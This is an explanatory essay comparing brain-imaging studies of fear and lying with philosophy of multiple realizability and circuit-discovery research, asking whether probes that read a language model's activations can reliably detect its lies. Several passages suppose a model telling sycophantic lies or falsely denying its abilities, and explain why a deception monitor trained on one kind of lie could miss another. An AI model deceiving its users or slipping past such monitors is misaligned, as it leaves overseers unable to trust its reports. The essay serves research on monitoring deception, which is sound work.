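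The laboratory has also used the new signature in an experiment with oxytocin, a hormone that affects social behaviour. *Oxytocin Reduces Subjective Fear in Naturalistic Social Contexts* (2025) reports that oxytocin reduced people's fear in social situations but not in others, and that the signature detected this reduction. One signature can therefore track two kinds of fear that respond differently to the same drug. Social fear might have partly separate causes, or oxytocin might change how threatening other people seem before any mechanism common to all fears acts.

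### What else the patterns might contain

*Mapping Emotions in the Brain Beyond Localization* (2026) contains abstracts from four researchers who spoke at a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium in March 2026. In by far the largest study, LaBar's team showed 150 film clips to 136 people and trained a classifier that could identify 15 emotional states from the brain activity of people whose data it had not been trained on. Emotion categories explained the brain patterns better than valence and arousal did. But the classifier reached its best accuracy with as few as seven dimensions, which suggests that the 15 states are different combinations of fewer shared components. Each emotion would then have a characteristic location in the space of those components without having its own mechanism.

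The other speakers suggested what the ingredients might be. Patrik Vuilleumier argued that networks across the brain track how novel an event is, how it bears on a person's goals and what it means socially. Saarimäki compared imagined emotions, films and stories with a task in which people imagined bodily sensations, and found that the sensations they reported were associated with activity in the secondary somatosensory cortex, an area that handles touch and other signals from the body. A fear decoder could be detecting any of these. Mohith Varma, a doctoral student who attended, asks in the society's *Down the Rashomon Hole* (2026) whether such features are part of what fear is or only tend to accompany it.

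Classifiers may also be detecting knowledge about emotions. In *More than labels* (2024), people processed emotion words without any attempt to make them feel the emotions, and their brain patterns were strikingly similar to those from experiments with highly emotional films and pictures. Kragel's group at Emory University studied this kind of knowledge directly, and eScienceCommons' *How the brain charts emotion in a map-like way* (2026) compares the result to a map with pleasantness as longitude and bodily reaction as latitude. According to Emory University (2026), the hippocampus represents the emotion concepts, and part of the prefrontal cortex tracks how they are distributed on the map. A decoder that could read positions on such a map would distinguish joy from fear even in someone who was only thinking about them.

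### Results that depend on the analysis

Ajay Satpute, the last of the four speakers, argued that the field's disagreements persist because researchers build their theories into their methods. He used data on fear to show that the same scans can support different conclusions, depending on the analysis.

Westlin, Singh and colleagues, including Barrett, make a similar case with a well-known dataset in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025). The data came from *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed* (2020), for which Horikawa and colleagues scanned five people watching more than 2,000 short silent videos that other people had rated for 34 emotions. In one analysis, they sorted each person's scans into clusters, and the clusters matched the emotion ratings. But they used only the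 voxels that the ratings predicted best, and they fixed the number of clusters at 27 because an earlier study of the ratings had found 27 emotions. Westlin and colleagues started from the whole brain and used a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters. They found 11 to 14 per person, and these clusters shared almost no information with the emotion ratings.

The reanalysis shows that the original clusters depended on choices that favoured emotion categories, but it is weaker evidence that each brain organises emotion in its own way. Westlin and colleagues report that clusters from different people had on average only 7% of their videos in common. However, the average would be only 8% even if two people each had 12 clusters that matched perfectly, because each cluster would overlap completely with one of the other person's clusters and not at all with the other 11. Better evidence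 that people differ is that two of the five had no cluster that shared at least 40% of its videos with anyone else's.

The clusters were also more closely related to the scanning session than to emotion. On a scale from 0 (no shared information) to 1 (complete dependence), the relationship was 0.19 for the session and about 0.01 for the emotion ratings. Clustering finds whatever varies most, which may include day-to-day changes in the scanner or the person. Horikawa and colleagues had trained decoders to predict the ratings from brain activity, and these worked for most of the emotions, though not reliably for envy, contempt or guilt. Westlin and colleagues did not repeat that analysis. Emotion could be readable in these scans and still account for very little of the difference between them, and the same could be true of deception in a language model.

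### Decoding a brain and decoding a model

A brain classifier and a probe both estimate a category from many units, and both can succeed for the wrong reasons. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against the "decoder's dictum" that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, the pattern probably represents it. Their argument applies equally well to probes. The lesson from the fear signatures also applies, since success on new people and new pictures doesn't guarantee success in a new kind of situation.

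The brain results themselves transfer less well to AI models, partly because scanners miss a lot. Discover describes an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which monkeys looked at faces. The researchers could use fMRI scans of a face-selective region to decode which way a face was pointing but not whose face it was, even though electrodes there detected neurons that responded to identity. So a brain classifier may fail to find a pattern common to all fears even if one exists. A probe in an AI model may fail because researchers chose the wrong layer or a probe too simple for the pattern, but not because the measurement was blurred.

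Experiments are also easier to repeat on a model than on a person. A frightening clip is less frightening the second time, and no two scans of a person are alike. A model given the same text computes essentially the same activations every time, so if two lies produce different activations, the difference comes from the lies or their wording. Researchers can change one word at a time to find out which. They can also retrain the model from a different random starting point, or without certain examples, to see whether the same signal for deception develops, whereas brain researchers can't rerun a person's development.

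The largest advantage of studying language models instead of brains is that causes are easier to test. Kragel and colleagues say that before treating a brain pattern as a marker of a mental event, researchers should show that the pattern is causally related to the event, detects it reliably, and responds to nothing else. A scan can provide evidence on the last two. Oxytocin and electrodes are blunt ways of testing the first, because nobody can switch on one pattern across a human brain and leave everything else alone. Researchers can do almost exactly that in a language model. For example, *Decoding and controlling emotion in LLMs through human-aligned representational geometry* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the emotion features read from a model can also control the emotional tone of its writing.

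These advantages don't make the labels more reliable. Varma points out that a researcher can check whether someone saw a red circle, but must rely on the person's own report of whether a film was frightening. A model's report is no more reliable, and the researcher can't rely on it at all when the question is whether the model has lied.

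## Brain imaging of people who lie

In most brain-imaging studies of lying, the researchers tell people when to lie. In a typical early experiment, they gave participants two playing cards, told them to admit having one and deny having the other, and scanned their brains while showing them these and other cards. In a more elaborate version in 2005, Kozel and colleagues had each participant "steal" a ring or a watch, put it in a locker and then deny having taken either, so one denial was a lie and the other was true. The researchers compared brain activity during lies with activity during true answers, and treated the difference as the neural mark of lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe relies on a similar comparison between dishonest and honest instructions.

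Meta-analyses of these studies agree fairly well about where the extra activity occurs. Christ, Van Essen and colleagues (2009), in *The contributions of prefrontal cortex and executive control to deception*, found it in several parts of the prefrontal cortex, the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the parietal cortex. Lisofsky and colleagues (2014) included more realistic experiments, in which people interacted with one another, and reported almost the same network. Meier, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, covered 45 studies and again found the insula, parts of the frontal cortex and the supramarginal gyrus, part of the inferior parietal lobule.

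These 45 studies did not all measure the same thing. Meier and colleagues classified 26 as using only instructed lies and 10 as using only lies that people chose to tell. Eight used neither, and some of these asked people to judge lies or test a logical rule. Results also vary widely between studies, and no region is more active during lying in nearly all of them. Some of this comes from small samples and different statistical methods, so the variation is only weak evidence that lies themselves differ.

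### What these regions do when nobody is lying

Liars usually have to keep two versions of events in mind and hold back the true one, which comes more naturally. In the first fMRI study of lying, Spence and colleagues predicted that holding back the truth would increase activity in the lower part of the prefrontal cortex, and it did. But people also hold back a natural response without lying, for example when they see the word "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink colour.

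Christ and colleagues compared their map of lying with maps of three general abilities: working memory, inhibiting a response and switching between tasks. Ten of the 13 peaks in the map of lying matched at least one of the other maps. The upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex and the rear of the parietal cortex matched working memory in particular, while the anterior insula and anterior cingulate matched several abilities.

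Meier and colleagues looked up their regions in a database of more than 3,400 brain-imaging papers. The left insula was most strongly associated with language, attention and reasoning, and the right insula with attention and pain. The left superior frontal gyrus was associated with attention and working memory, and the task most strongly linked to it was pressing a button.

The inferior parietal lobule didn't match any of the three abilities that Christ and colleagues examined, so it is the most promising place to look for something specific to lying. Lisofsky and colleagues followed up this result because they thought deception was partly a social process. Parietal regions are also active when people work out what somebody else believes, which liars often have to do.

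*The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* provides some evidence for this social explanation. Its participants sometimes told the truth in order to deceive, as someone might who expects not to be believed. This produced more activity than plain truth-telling where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet, in the precuneus and in several other areas, and the pattern was very similar to that for ordinary lies. A detector based on these areas might catch a misleading but true statement like Mr Bronston's if they respond to the intention to mislead. But if they respond to thinking about another person's beliefs, the detector would also wrongly flag honest persuasion.

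Some of the brain activity attributed to lying also appears when people aren't answering a question. Three people who had each picked a number in advance showed more frontal and parietal activity when that number appeared on a screen, whether they denied picking it or only looked at it. Gamer and colleagues had people memorise a banknote and a playing card, then press the same button for every picture. The memorised items increased activity in prefrontal and insular areas that earlier studies had associated with lying. In the card and theft experiments, the lies were always about the item that mattered to the participant, so the scans may have detected recognition instead of deception.

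Honest answers don't all produce the same brain activity either. Greene and Paxton (2009), in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, paid people for correctly predicting coin flips and sometimes let them report their own accuracy. They identified cheats by their improbably high reported accuracy. The cheats showed extra activity in prefrontal control regions both when they cheated and when they passed up a chance to cheat. People who behaved honestly throughout showed no more activity when they could cheat than when they couldn't. A detector based on control activity could therefore mistake a tempted person's honest report for a lie. The result also counts against the idea that honesty has a single mechanism, at least if the mechanism includes the decision to be honest.

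### Rehearsed and spontaneous lies

*Neural correlates of different types of deception* (Ganis, Kosslyn and colleagues, 2003) directly compared brain activity during two kinds of lie in the same experiment. People had memorised some of the lies as part of a coherent story, and made up others on the spot that didn't fit into a story. The memorised lies produced more activity in the right anterior frontal cortex, while the spontaneous lies produced more in the anterior cingulate and in visual areas at the back of the brain.

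Both kinds of lie also produced more activity than telling the truth did in several brain areas, including the front of the prefrontal cortex and the parahippocampal gyrus, which is important for memory. Ganis and colleagues concluded that different types of deception depend at least partly on distinct networks. The qualification "at least partly" is needed because the results fit a common component with additions for each kind of lie just as well as they fit two largely separate mechanisms.

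The rehearsed lies were both memorised and coherent, while the spontaneous ones were neither, so the experiment can't show which of these differences affected brain activity. The effect may not be specific to deception, since reciting a memorised truth probably differs from describing something for the first time in some of the same ways. To separate these possibilities, researchers would also need to test rehearsed and unrehearsed truths, and check whether rehearsal changes brain activity more for lies than for truths.

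Rehearsal is a serious problem for a detector. Practice generally reduces prefrontal activity as a task becomes automatic. In a behavioural experiment, training people to lie removed the usual difference in speed between their lies and their true answers. People who expect to be interrogated have good reason to practise. Telling the truth may even take more effort than lying if the truth is painful and the lie is familiar.

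*Neural processes underlying self- and other-related lies* (2009) found a similar mixture of shared and separate activity. The regions whose activity varied with how well people performed were partly different for lies about oneself and lies about others. Both kinds of lie also involved a network of cingulate, insular and prefrontal regions. This network limits performance in interference tasks too, where people must override a competing response, so it is not specific to lying.

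### A lie detector that also detected selfishness

The studies so far mostly measured which regions were active. In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) instead trained a classifier on activity across the whole brain, as emotion researchers had done, and checked what it had learned.

They analysed scans of 33 people playing two games. In both, the participant saw two ways of dividing money, such as $10 for the participant and $7 for a partner, or the reverse. The participant then sent a message to the partner, who had to choose between the options without seeing the amounts. In the deception game, the message was a factual claim, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". In the control game, it was only a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". Recommending the option that paid the participant more therefore required a lie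 only in the deception game. Participants recommended it 54.6% of the time in that game and 61.9% of the time in the control game.

The researchers trained the classifier on 32 people's choices in the deception game and tested it on the remaining person, repeating this for each of the 33 people. The classifier correctly identified which of two scans was which for 26 of them (78.8%) when given one averaged over a person's lies and one averaged over the same person's truthful messages. On single messages, its AUROC was only 0.566.

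These two figures are consistent with the same weak signal. If the noise in each scan is independent, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.566 on single messages should rank the average of 20 lies above the average of 20 truths about 77% of the time. But computing those averages requires already knowing which messages are lies. The lower figure applies to an interrogator judging a single answer. If scores for lies and truths follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of truthful messages would catch fewer than 2% of lies.

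Lee and colleagues then applied the same classifier to the control game, where nobody could lie. It distinguished selfish from generous recommendations for 69.7% of people, with an AUROC of 0.554 on single choices. Neither figure was significantly lower than the equivalent figure for lies. The classifier also did no better than chance at separating lies from merely selfish choices. Every lie in the deception game recommended the selfish option, so the classifier could succeed by detecting selfishness or something that accompanies it, such as weighing one's own gain against another person's.

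To remove the confound, the team developed a method called dual-goal tuning, which looks for weights that predict lying but do no better than chance in the control game. Writing b for the original weights and c for how strongly activity at each location varies with selfishness in the control game, the new weights are

b − λ × (b · c / c · c) × c

where λ sets how much of the overlap to remove.

Suppose there are only two locations. Lying raises activity by 2 in the first and 1 in the second, while an honest but selfish choice raises both by 1. A classifier trained on lies might have the weights (2, 1), which give lies a score of 5 and selfish choices a score of 3. With λ = 1, the correction subtracts 1.5 from each weight, leaving (0.5, −0.5). Lies now score 0.5 and selfish choices score 0. If noise at each location is independent with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC for lies against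 ordinary truths falls from 0.94 to 0.69, because the correction removed a signal that helped separate them.

In the real data, the correction removed nearly all of the relationship with selfishness, while the AUROC for lies fell only from 0.566 to 0.560. These figures are uncertain by about two percentage points, so the true drop could have been larger. The corrected classifier could also distinguish lies from merely selfish choices, though with an AUROC of only 0.533. Three other methods, including leaving out the most confounded regions, could not do this. Leaving out regions works badly when the same locations carry both signals.

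Before the correction, even a visual area at the back of the brain predicted lying, but afterwards it no longer did. The superior frontal gyrus and part of the anterior cingulate kept some of their predictive power. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the remaining signal is unique to deception. Unlike the control game, the deception game required participants to consider whether a message was true, and it may also have required more self-control or more thought about the impression they were making. The control game removed one group of confounds, but researchers would need other control tasks to remove these.

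### Accuracy in the laboratory and lies outside it

A brain signature can be useful for detecting lies even if it also occurs without lying. Lee and colleagues compare the problem to a pregnancy test, which measures a hormone that certain cancers also raise. The test works well for most people, but badly for patients with those cancers. A brain-based lie detector could also be useful if nothing else in the situation produced the same activity. The meta-analyses give some reason for optimism, since similar regions appear across many tasks, and a classifier trained on some people can do better than chance on others.

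Earlier studies often reported impressive accuracy. Using the same set of scans, Langleben and colleagues distinguished individual lies from truths with 78% accuracy, and Davatzikos and colleagues did so with 88%. But participants pressed the button for true answers much less often than the button for lies, so the analyses may have detected how unusual the button press was rather than whether the answer was a lie. Studies that combined many answers from each person reported accuracies from 69% to 100%. In one that reported 100%, accuracy fell to 33% when people made imperceptible movements of their fingers and toes.

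A method can catch most liars and still flag many innocent people. Kozel and colleagues tested people on whom their method had already worked once. It flagged everyone who had committed a mock crime, along with 67% of those who had not. At these rates, if one suspect in ten were guilty, about six of every seven people flagged would be innocent. The choice of questions also matters. The Comparison Question Test compares reactions to questions about a crime with reactions to other uncomfortable questions. *Deception detection with behavioral autonomic and neural measures* (2016) points out that measuring the brain instead of sweating cannot fix this test if the questions are a poor basis for comparison.

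We don't know how much we can learn about real lies from instructed ones. When an experimenter tells a volunteer to give false answers, the experimenter isn't deceived, and the volunteer usually has little to gain or lose. *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials*, a study of electrical activity in the brain, acknowledges that instructed lies leave out emotion and motive but argues that they still capture the essential mental operations. That argument is reasonable if the essential operation is producing a false answer, but less convincing if it is deciding to deceive or keeping track of what the victim believes.

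Feng, Hung and Hsieh, in *Detecting spontaneous deception in the brain*, point out that lying was usually harder than telling the truth in earlier experiments, so a lie detector might have been detecting effort. They also note that no one had tested whether findings carried over between instructed and spontaneous responses. Finding the same regions active in both is not enough to show a shared mechanism for lying, because general effort could activate them in both.

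Spontaneous lies do involve many of the familiar regions. *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex* reports more activity during these lies than during truthful answers in the anterior cingulate, the anterior insula on both sides, the left prefrontal cortex and the right caudate, a structure deep in the brain. In most of these regions, the increase seemed to occur mainly when lying put the participant's reputation at risk, although the difference was statistically clear only in part of the left insula. The caudate was more active during lies whether or not reputation was at stake, so it is a better candidate for a common signal in that experiment. But it is also active in many tasks that involve rewards, so it would need the same kind of test Lee and colleagues gave their classifier.

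## Multiple realizability, in philosophy and in neural networks

Brain scans have not settled whether all fears, or all lies, share a mechanism. Philosophers debate the more general question of whether we should expect a psychological kind to match a physical one. The debate goes back to 1967, when Hilary Putnam asked what the brains of all animals that feel pain have in common.

### From octopus pain to the laws of psychology

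Putnam's target was the mind-brain identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state, such as pain, is the same thing as some kind of brain state. If this is true, a human, a reptile and an octopus in pain must all be in the same physical state, and no creature that is incapable of pain could ever be in it. Putnam thought this almost certainly false, because their brains are so different. To realize a mental kind is, roughly, to be the physical state that does its job, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out Putnam's argument like this:

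1. Different physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds.
2. If different physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so later disputes are about whether premise 1 is true and how much follows from the conclusion. One counterexample would refute the identity theory, because its defenders meant it to cover every mental kind. Putnam preferred functionalism, which defines pain by its functional role, as the state that injury causes and that leads to distress and attempts to find relief.

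In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument from single mental states to whole sciences. Reducing psychology to physics would mean deriving its laws from physical laws, with the help of "bridge laws" that link each psychological kind to a physical one. Fodor's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reducing psychology to physics requires a physical kind that occurs exactly when each psychological kind does.
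2. For a multiply realizable kind such as pain, the only physical match is a list joined by "or": this state in humans, or that state in octopuses, and so on.
3. A list of such different things is not a physical kind, because it does not appear in any physical law.
4. So psychology does not reduce to physics.

Fodor still thought that every individual pain was a physical event, and denied only that all pains were physical events of the same type. Similarly, every lie a language model tells is a pattern of computation, but it is an open question whether all its lies are patterns of the same type.

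On Fodor's view, psychology can have its own laws. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the example of an American pedestrian who sees a car crash, goes to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. We can predict that he will dial 1 again, because we know what he saw, what he knows about emergency numbers and what he intends. We wouldn't find this pattern by studying neurons, since people can learn the number and notice an accident through many different neural events. In the same way, we might predict that a model trained to please its users will praise a weak manuscript, whatever happens inside it. But a monitor that reads activations works only if the events inside the model have something in common across cases.

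### Jade, lupus and lies

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted for the sake of argument that mental kinds are multiply realizable, but concluded that this was a problem for psychology. His example was jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green. We would expect the next piece to be green too. If we then discovered that every piece we had examined was jadeite, we would have learned a lot about jadeite and nothing about nephrite, even though every piece was jade.

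A category is projectible if its observed members are good evidence about its unobserved members. According to Kim, jade fails this test because a mineral's properties depend on its microstructure, and the two kinds of jade have different microstructures. A category doesn't fail just because we can divide it in two, since we can do that to any category. Every emerald is either African or non-African, for example, but African emeralds are still good evidence about the others because we believe they are alike in the ways that matter.

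Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates the reasoning with a medical case. Suppose records show that ibuprofen helped all of 50,000 people with arthritis. These people also belong to the larger group of people who have arthritis or lupus. If the records were good evidence about this whole group, they would be good evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus. That is absurd, because the records contain no information about lupus.

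Kim thought the same problem arose for pain. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, that is because of how human brains work, and we have no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains work quite differently. He also used Fodor's third step to argue against Fodor. Pain occurs exactly when one of its physical realizations occurs, so if the list of realizations is too mixed to appear in laws, pain should be too mixed as well. Psychology would then split into separate theories of human pain, reptile pain and so on, just as a theory of jade is only a theory of jadeite plus a theory of nephrite.

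This matters when researchers train a detector on some lies and apply it to others. Suppose a probe catches 95% of 10,000 sycophantic lies. The researchers then know the catch rate for such lies to within about half a percentage point. If the model uses a different mechanism when it denies its own abilities, they have learned as little about the catch rate for denials as they would learn about lupus from the arthritis records. Testing another 10,000 sycophantic lies wouldn't help. A test that included both kinds of lie might not expose the problem either. If nine in ten of the test lies were sycophantic, a probe that caught 99% of those and only 1% of the denials would still catch 89% overall.

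Block thought Kim was partly right, but objected that projectibility comes in degrees and depends on which property we want to predict. Pens are made of many different materials, but we can be confident that the next pen won't dissolve in its own ink, because people design pens to work. We are much less able to predict what it is made of from the materials of a few other pens. Block made a similar distinction in psychology. When animals learn that something is good to eat, they extend the lesson to similar things according to a regular curve. This curve has turned up in both pigeons and people, and Block would expect it in any evolved creature because generalizing this way is useful. By contrast, some people who have lost a hand feel it being touched when someone touches their cheek. This happens because the brain areas for the hand and the cheek are next to each other, so we shouldn't expect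 it in a creature with a different brain.

Some properties of lies are probably of the more predictable kind. Training that rewards successful lies should make them plausible and consistent with what the listener knows, whatever mechanism produces them. But the direction that a probe reads depends on how the model happens to realize the behaviour, much like the position of the hand area in the brain. On Block's account, such properties are the least likely to carry over from one realization to another.

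Still, a detector can work across very different realizations if they share a side effect, such as the stress that interrogators look for. Temperature also has different realizations. In a gas, it is determined by the average energy of moving molecules, but the molecules of a solid can only vibrate in place, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. A thermometer calibrated in air still works in water because hot air and hot water both pass energy to it.

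### When two mechanisms count as different

Several philosophers have questioned whether psychological kinds are as multiply realizable as Putnam and Fodor thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an influential objection from William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, who argued in 1999 that the usual examples describe mental states in less detail than brain states. Philosophers count a human and an octopus as being in the same mental state because their behaviour is loosely similar, but count their brain states as different because of small details. Bechtel and Mundale thought the mental and physical kinds would match if we described both in equal detail. They pointed out that vision researchers make progress by comparing the brains of different species, assuming that those brains process images in the same way. Ken Aizawa replied that such comparisons could succeed without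 that assumption.

We can easily create the same mismatch in a language model by comparing "deception", a broad description of behaviour, with a list of connections between components, a detailed description of a mechanism. It would be fairer to compare a detailed circuit with a narrow behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic, or to compare deception in general with a broad series of steps, such as retrieving a belief and overriding it. But the designers of a monitor can't choose whichever level of detail makes the mechanisms match. If two lies involved the same broad steps in different layers and along different directions, a probe fitted to one could miss the other.

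Lawrence Shapiro objected that not every difference between two objects makes them different realizers. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one don't realize "corkscrew" in different ways, because both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork and nothing else about them matters for the task. This led Shapiro to a dilemma. If two realizers share the properties that matter for their function, they are not really different realizers. If they don't share them, almost the only laws that cover both will be "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

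Aizawa's solution is that differences can compensate for one another. A long, thick wire can have the same electrical resistance as a short, thin one, although length and thickness both affect resistance. Two circuits could likewise combine different contributions and still make a model equally likely to lie.

Shapiro and Thomas Polger later proposed a stricter test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two systems must perform the same function in relevantly different ways, and those differences must contribute to what the systems have in common. Camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects pass this test, but the ferrets in a famous experiment do not. Researchers redirected signals from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and the ferrets could still see, but not as well as others. Polger and Shapiro concluded that the difference in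 the brain had produced a difference in vision, rather than the same vision in a different way. They think true cases of multiple realization are fairly rare. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that such a strict test probably excludes many cases that biologists find important, in which a living system keeps working despite changes in its parts.

Whether Polger and Shapiro are right makes little difference for monitoring. Suppose a model's sycophantic lies and its denials of ability rely on different components, and the denials hold up better under questioning. By Polger and Shapiro's standards, these might be two functions rather than one function realized in two ways. Either way, a probe trained on the sycophantic lies could miss the denials. Bechtel and Mundale's objection is more encouraging for monitoring, because if they are right, the mechanisms may be more alike than they first appear.

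When scientists find two mechanisms behind one kind, they can keep the kind or split it. Aizawa and Carl Gillett discuss memory, which psychologists have divided into several systems. They argue that scientists don't automatically discard a kind when they find several realizers for it, and that the decision depends on what psychologists need the kind for. Carl Craver adds that splitting kinds by mechanism still involves human choices, such as where one mechanism ends and how similar two must be to count as the same. A company could reasonably keep "deception" as a single category in its rules for what a model may do, but split it into several to train detectors.

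### Different models, backup parts and different occasions

Putnam compared species, and the nearest equivalent for AI is to compare models. The philosopher David Lewis noted that the winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 03 the next without contradiction. Similarly, pain could be one state in humans and another in octopuses. Kim accepted this and expected each mental state to have a single physical basis within each type of structure. If deception varies only from model to model, that variation doesn't undermine a monitor fitted to one model, and its designers can fit another to the next model. They might also have to refit a monitor after further training, since that changes the model.

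Variation within one system is more troublesome. Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different parts can perform the same function, as when other parts of A.M.'s brain apparently took over from her damaged amygdala. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples from language models. When researchers disabled important attention heads, which move information between tokens, backup heads contributed more. And when Llama-2 7B reasoned step by step, several pathways contributed the same answer in parallel.

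Parallel pathways cause a monitor to miss lies only if the model sometimes uses a pathway that the monitor doesn't read. Backup pathways also complicate experiments. If researchers disable a component and the model keeps lying, that component may still have caused the earlier lies, with a backup taking over once it was disabled.

A single model could also use different mechanisms on different occasions, just as a rat has separate circuits for responding to predators and to rivals. This is the most serious possibility for a monitor, because every lie in the monitor's training data might come from one mechanism and the first important lie after deployment from another. The philosopher Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that even one person's mental states might be multiply realizable at a single moment, though he stressed that nobody knew whether they were. According to the Open Encyclopedia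 of Cognitive Science, most theorists treat such questions as empirical, and the evidence so far is that memory is probably multiply realizable and water is not.

### Several explanations for one small network

Researchers can test some of these possibilities exhaustively in artificial networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A network could compute this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either holds.

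Méloux and colleagues tried both of the main strategies for explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. With this strategy, they found many circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly, and more than one consistent interpretation of a given circuit. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its steps. Researchers test a match by changing the activations that supposedly represent a step and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. More than one algorithm passed this test perfectly, and the same algorithm matched several different sets of neurons.

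These results show that the usual tests couldn't identify which algorithm the network was running, or where, but not that it was running several at once. XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few ways to tell explanations apart, although Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

A circuit that reproduced all of a model's known lies might not be the only one that could, and disabling it might not stop the model from lying. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept explanations that allow them to predict or control behaviour, even if other explanations fit equally well. That standard suits monitoring if the predictions also hold for lies unlike those used to find the circuit.

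### A task with more than one circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on other versions. They used GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and four tasks:

- working out who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"
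- recalling which object is in which box
- adding numbers
- continuing a repeated sequence

They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter, and searched for a separate circuit for each variant.

To judge a circuit, they switched off the rest of the model and measured how strongly it still preferred the right answer to a particular wrong one. The score is

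faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

where each term is the strength of that preference, and the baseline is the preference with the circuit switched off too. If the full model prefers the right answer by 4, the baseline is −4 and the circuit prefers it by 2, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants (32%), each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits transferred, and in 7 pairs neither did. Counted individually, 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. Results also depended on the task. Circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs for repeated sequences, but for only 3 of the 21 pairs for working out the recipient. In one of the larger models, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that item and only 0.27 on the eighth.

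The one-way transfers are hard to interpret. As Rai and colleagues acknowledge, one variant's mechanism might include the other's, or the two might be different but partly overlap. A transfer also counted as a failure whenever the loss of faithfulness exceeded the noise in the test data, so some failures may have involved only a small loss. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

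In the same study, Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition and box problems, the circuit equivalent of training a pooled probe. The mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the circuits found on each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit only 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. The search had combined two largely different mechanisms, which could not be detected from the mixed circuit's scores alone. A single "deception circuit" found on a mixture of lies could likewise combine different mechanisms without its scores showing it.

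Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. This doesn't require deciding in advance which kinds of lie belong together. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms and test them by checking whether each group's circuit works on the other groups' examples.

### Different circuits that do the same work

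Bayat Makou and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their main task was copying. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C again, and must produce D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture of them. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five small models, which produced 75 circuits.

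The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for different frequency bands had an average overlap of only 0.37. But two circuits for the same band, found with different samples of words, had an overlap of only 0.39, so most of the difference came from the search for circuits rather than from word frequency.

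The circuits also functioned similarly. Connections selected for only one band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between a smaller common core and the full circuits. The researchers also replaced each model's activations for words from one band with its activations for words from another. The four larger models then gave the answer corresponding to the new activations at least 94% of the time, as often as when both sets of words came from the same band.

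To check whether the method could detect separate mechanisms, the team trained small networks to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six networks, disabling components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The same search method found circuits for the two rules that overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in networks where they are this distinct.

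The two studies are compatible, mainly because they varied different things. A model may need different operations to find the first and eighth items in a list, but copying a rare word requires the same operation as copying a common one. Similarly, flattering lies about a poem and a business plan might use the same mechanism, while falsely denying an ability might use another.

The way researchers search for circuits may explain some of Rai and colleagues' one-way transfers. Suppose a model copies words through two parallel paths, and either is enough for common words but rare words need both. A search that removes every unnecessary connection would keep one path for common words and both for rare ones. The circuit for rare words would then work on common words, but the circuit for common words would not work on rare ones, even though the model was doing the same thing in both cases. Bayat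 Makou and colleagues found such an asymmetry. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger, not to a separate mechanism.

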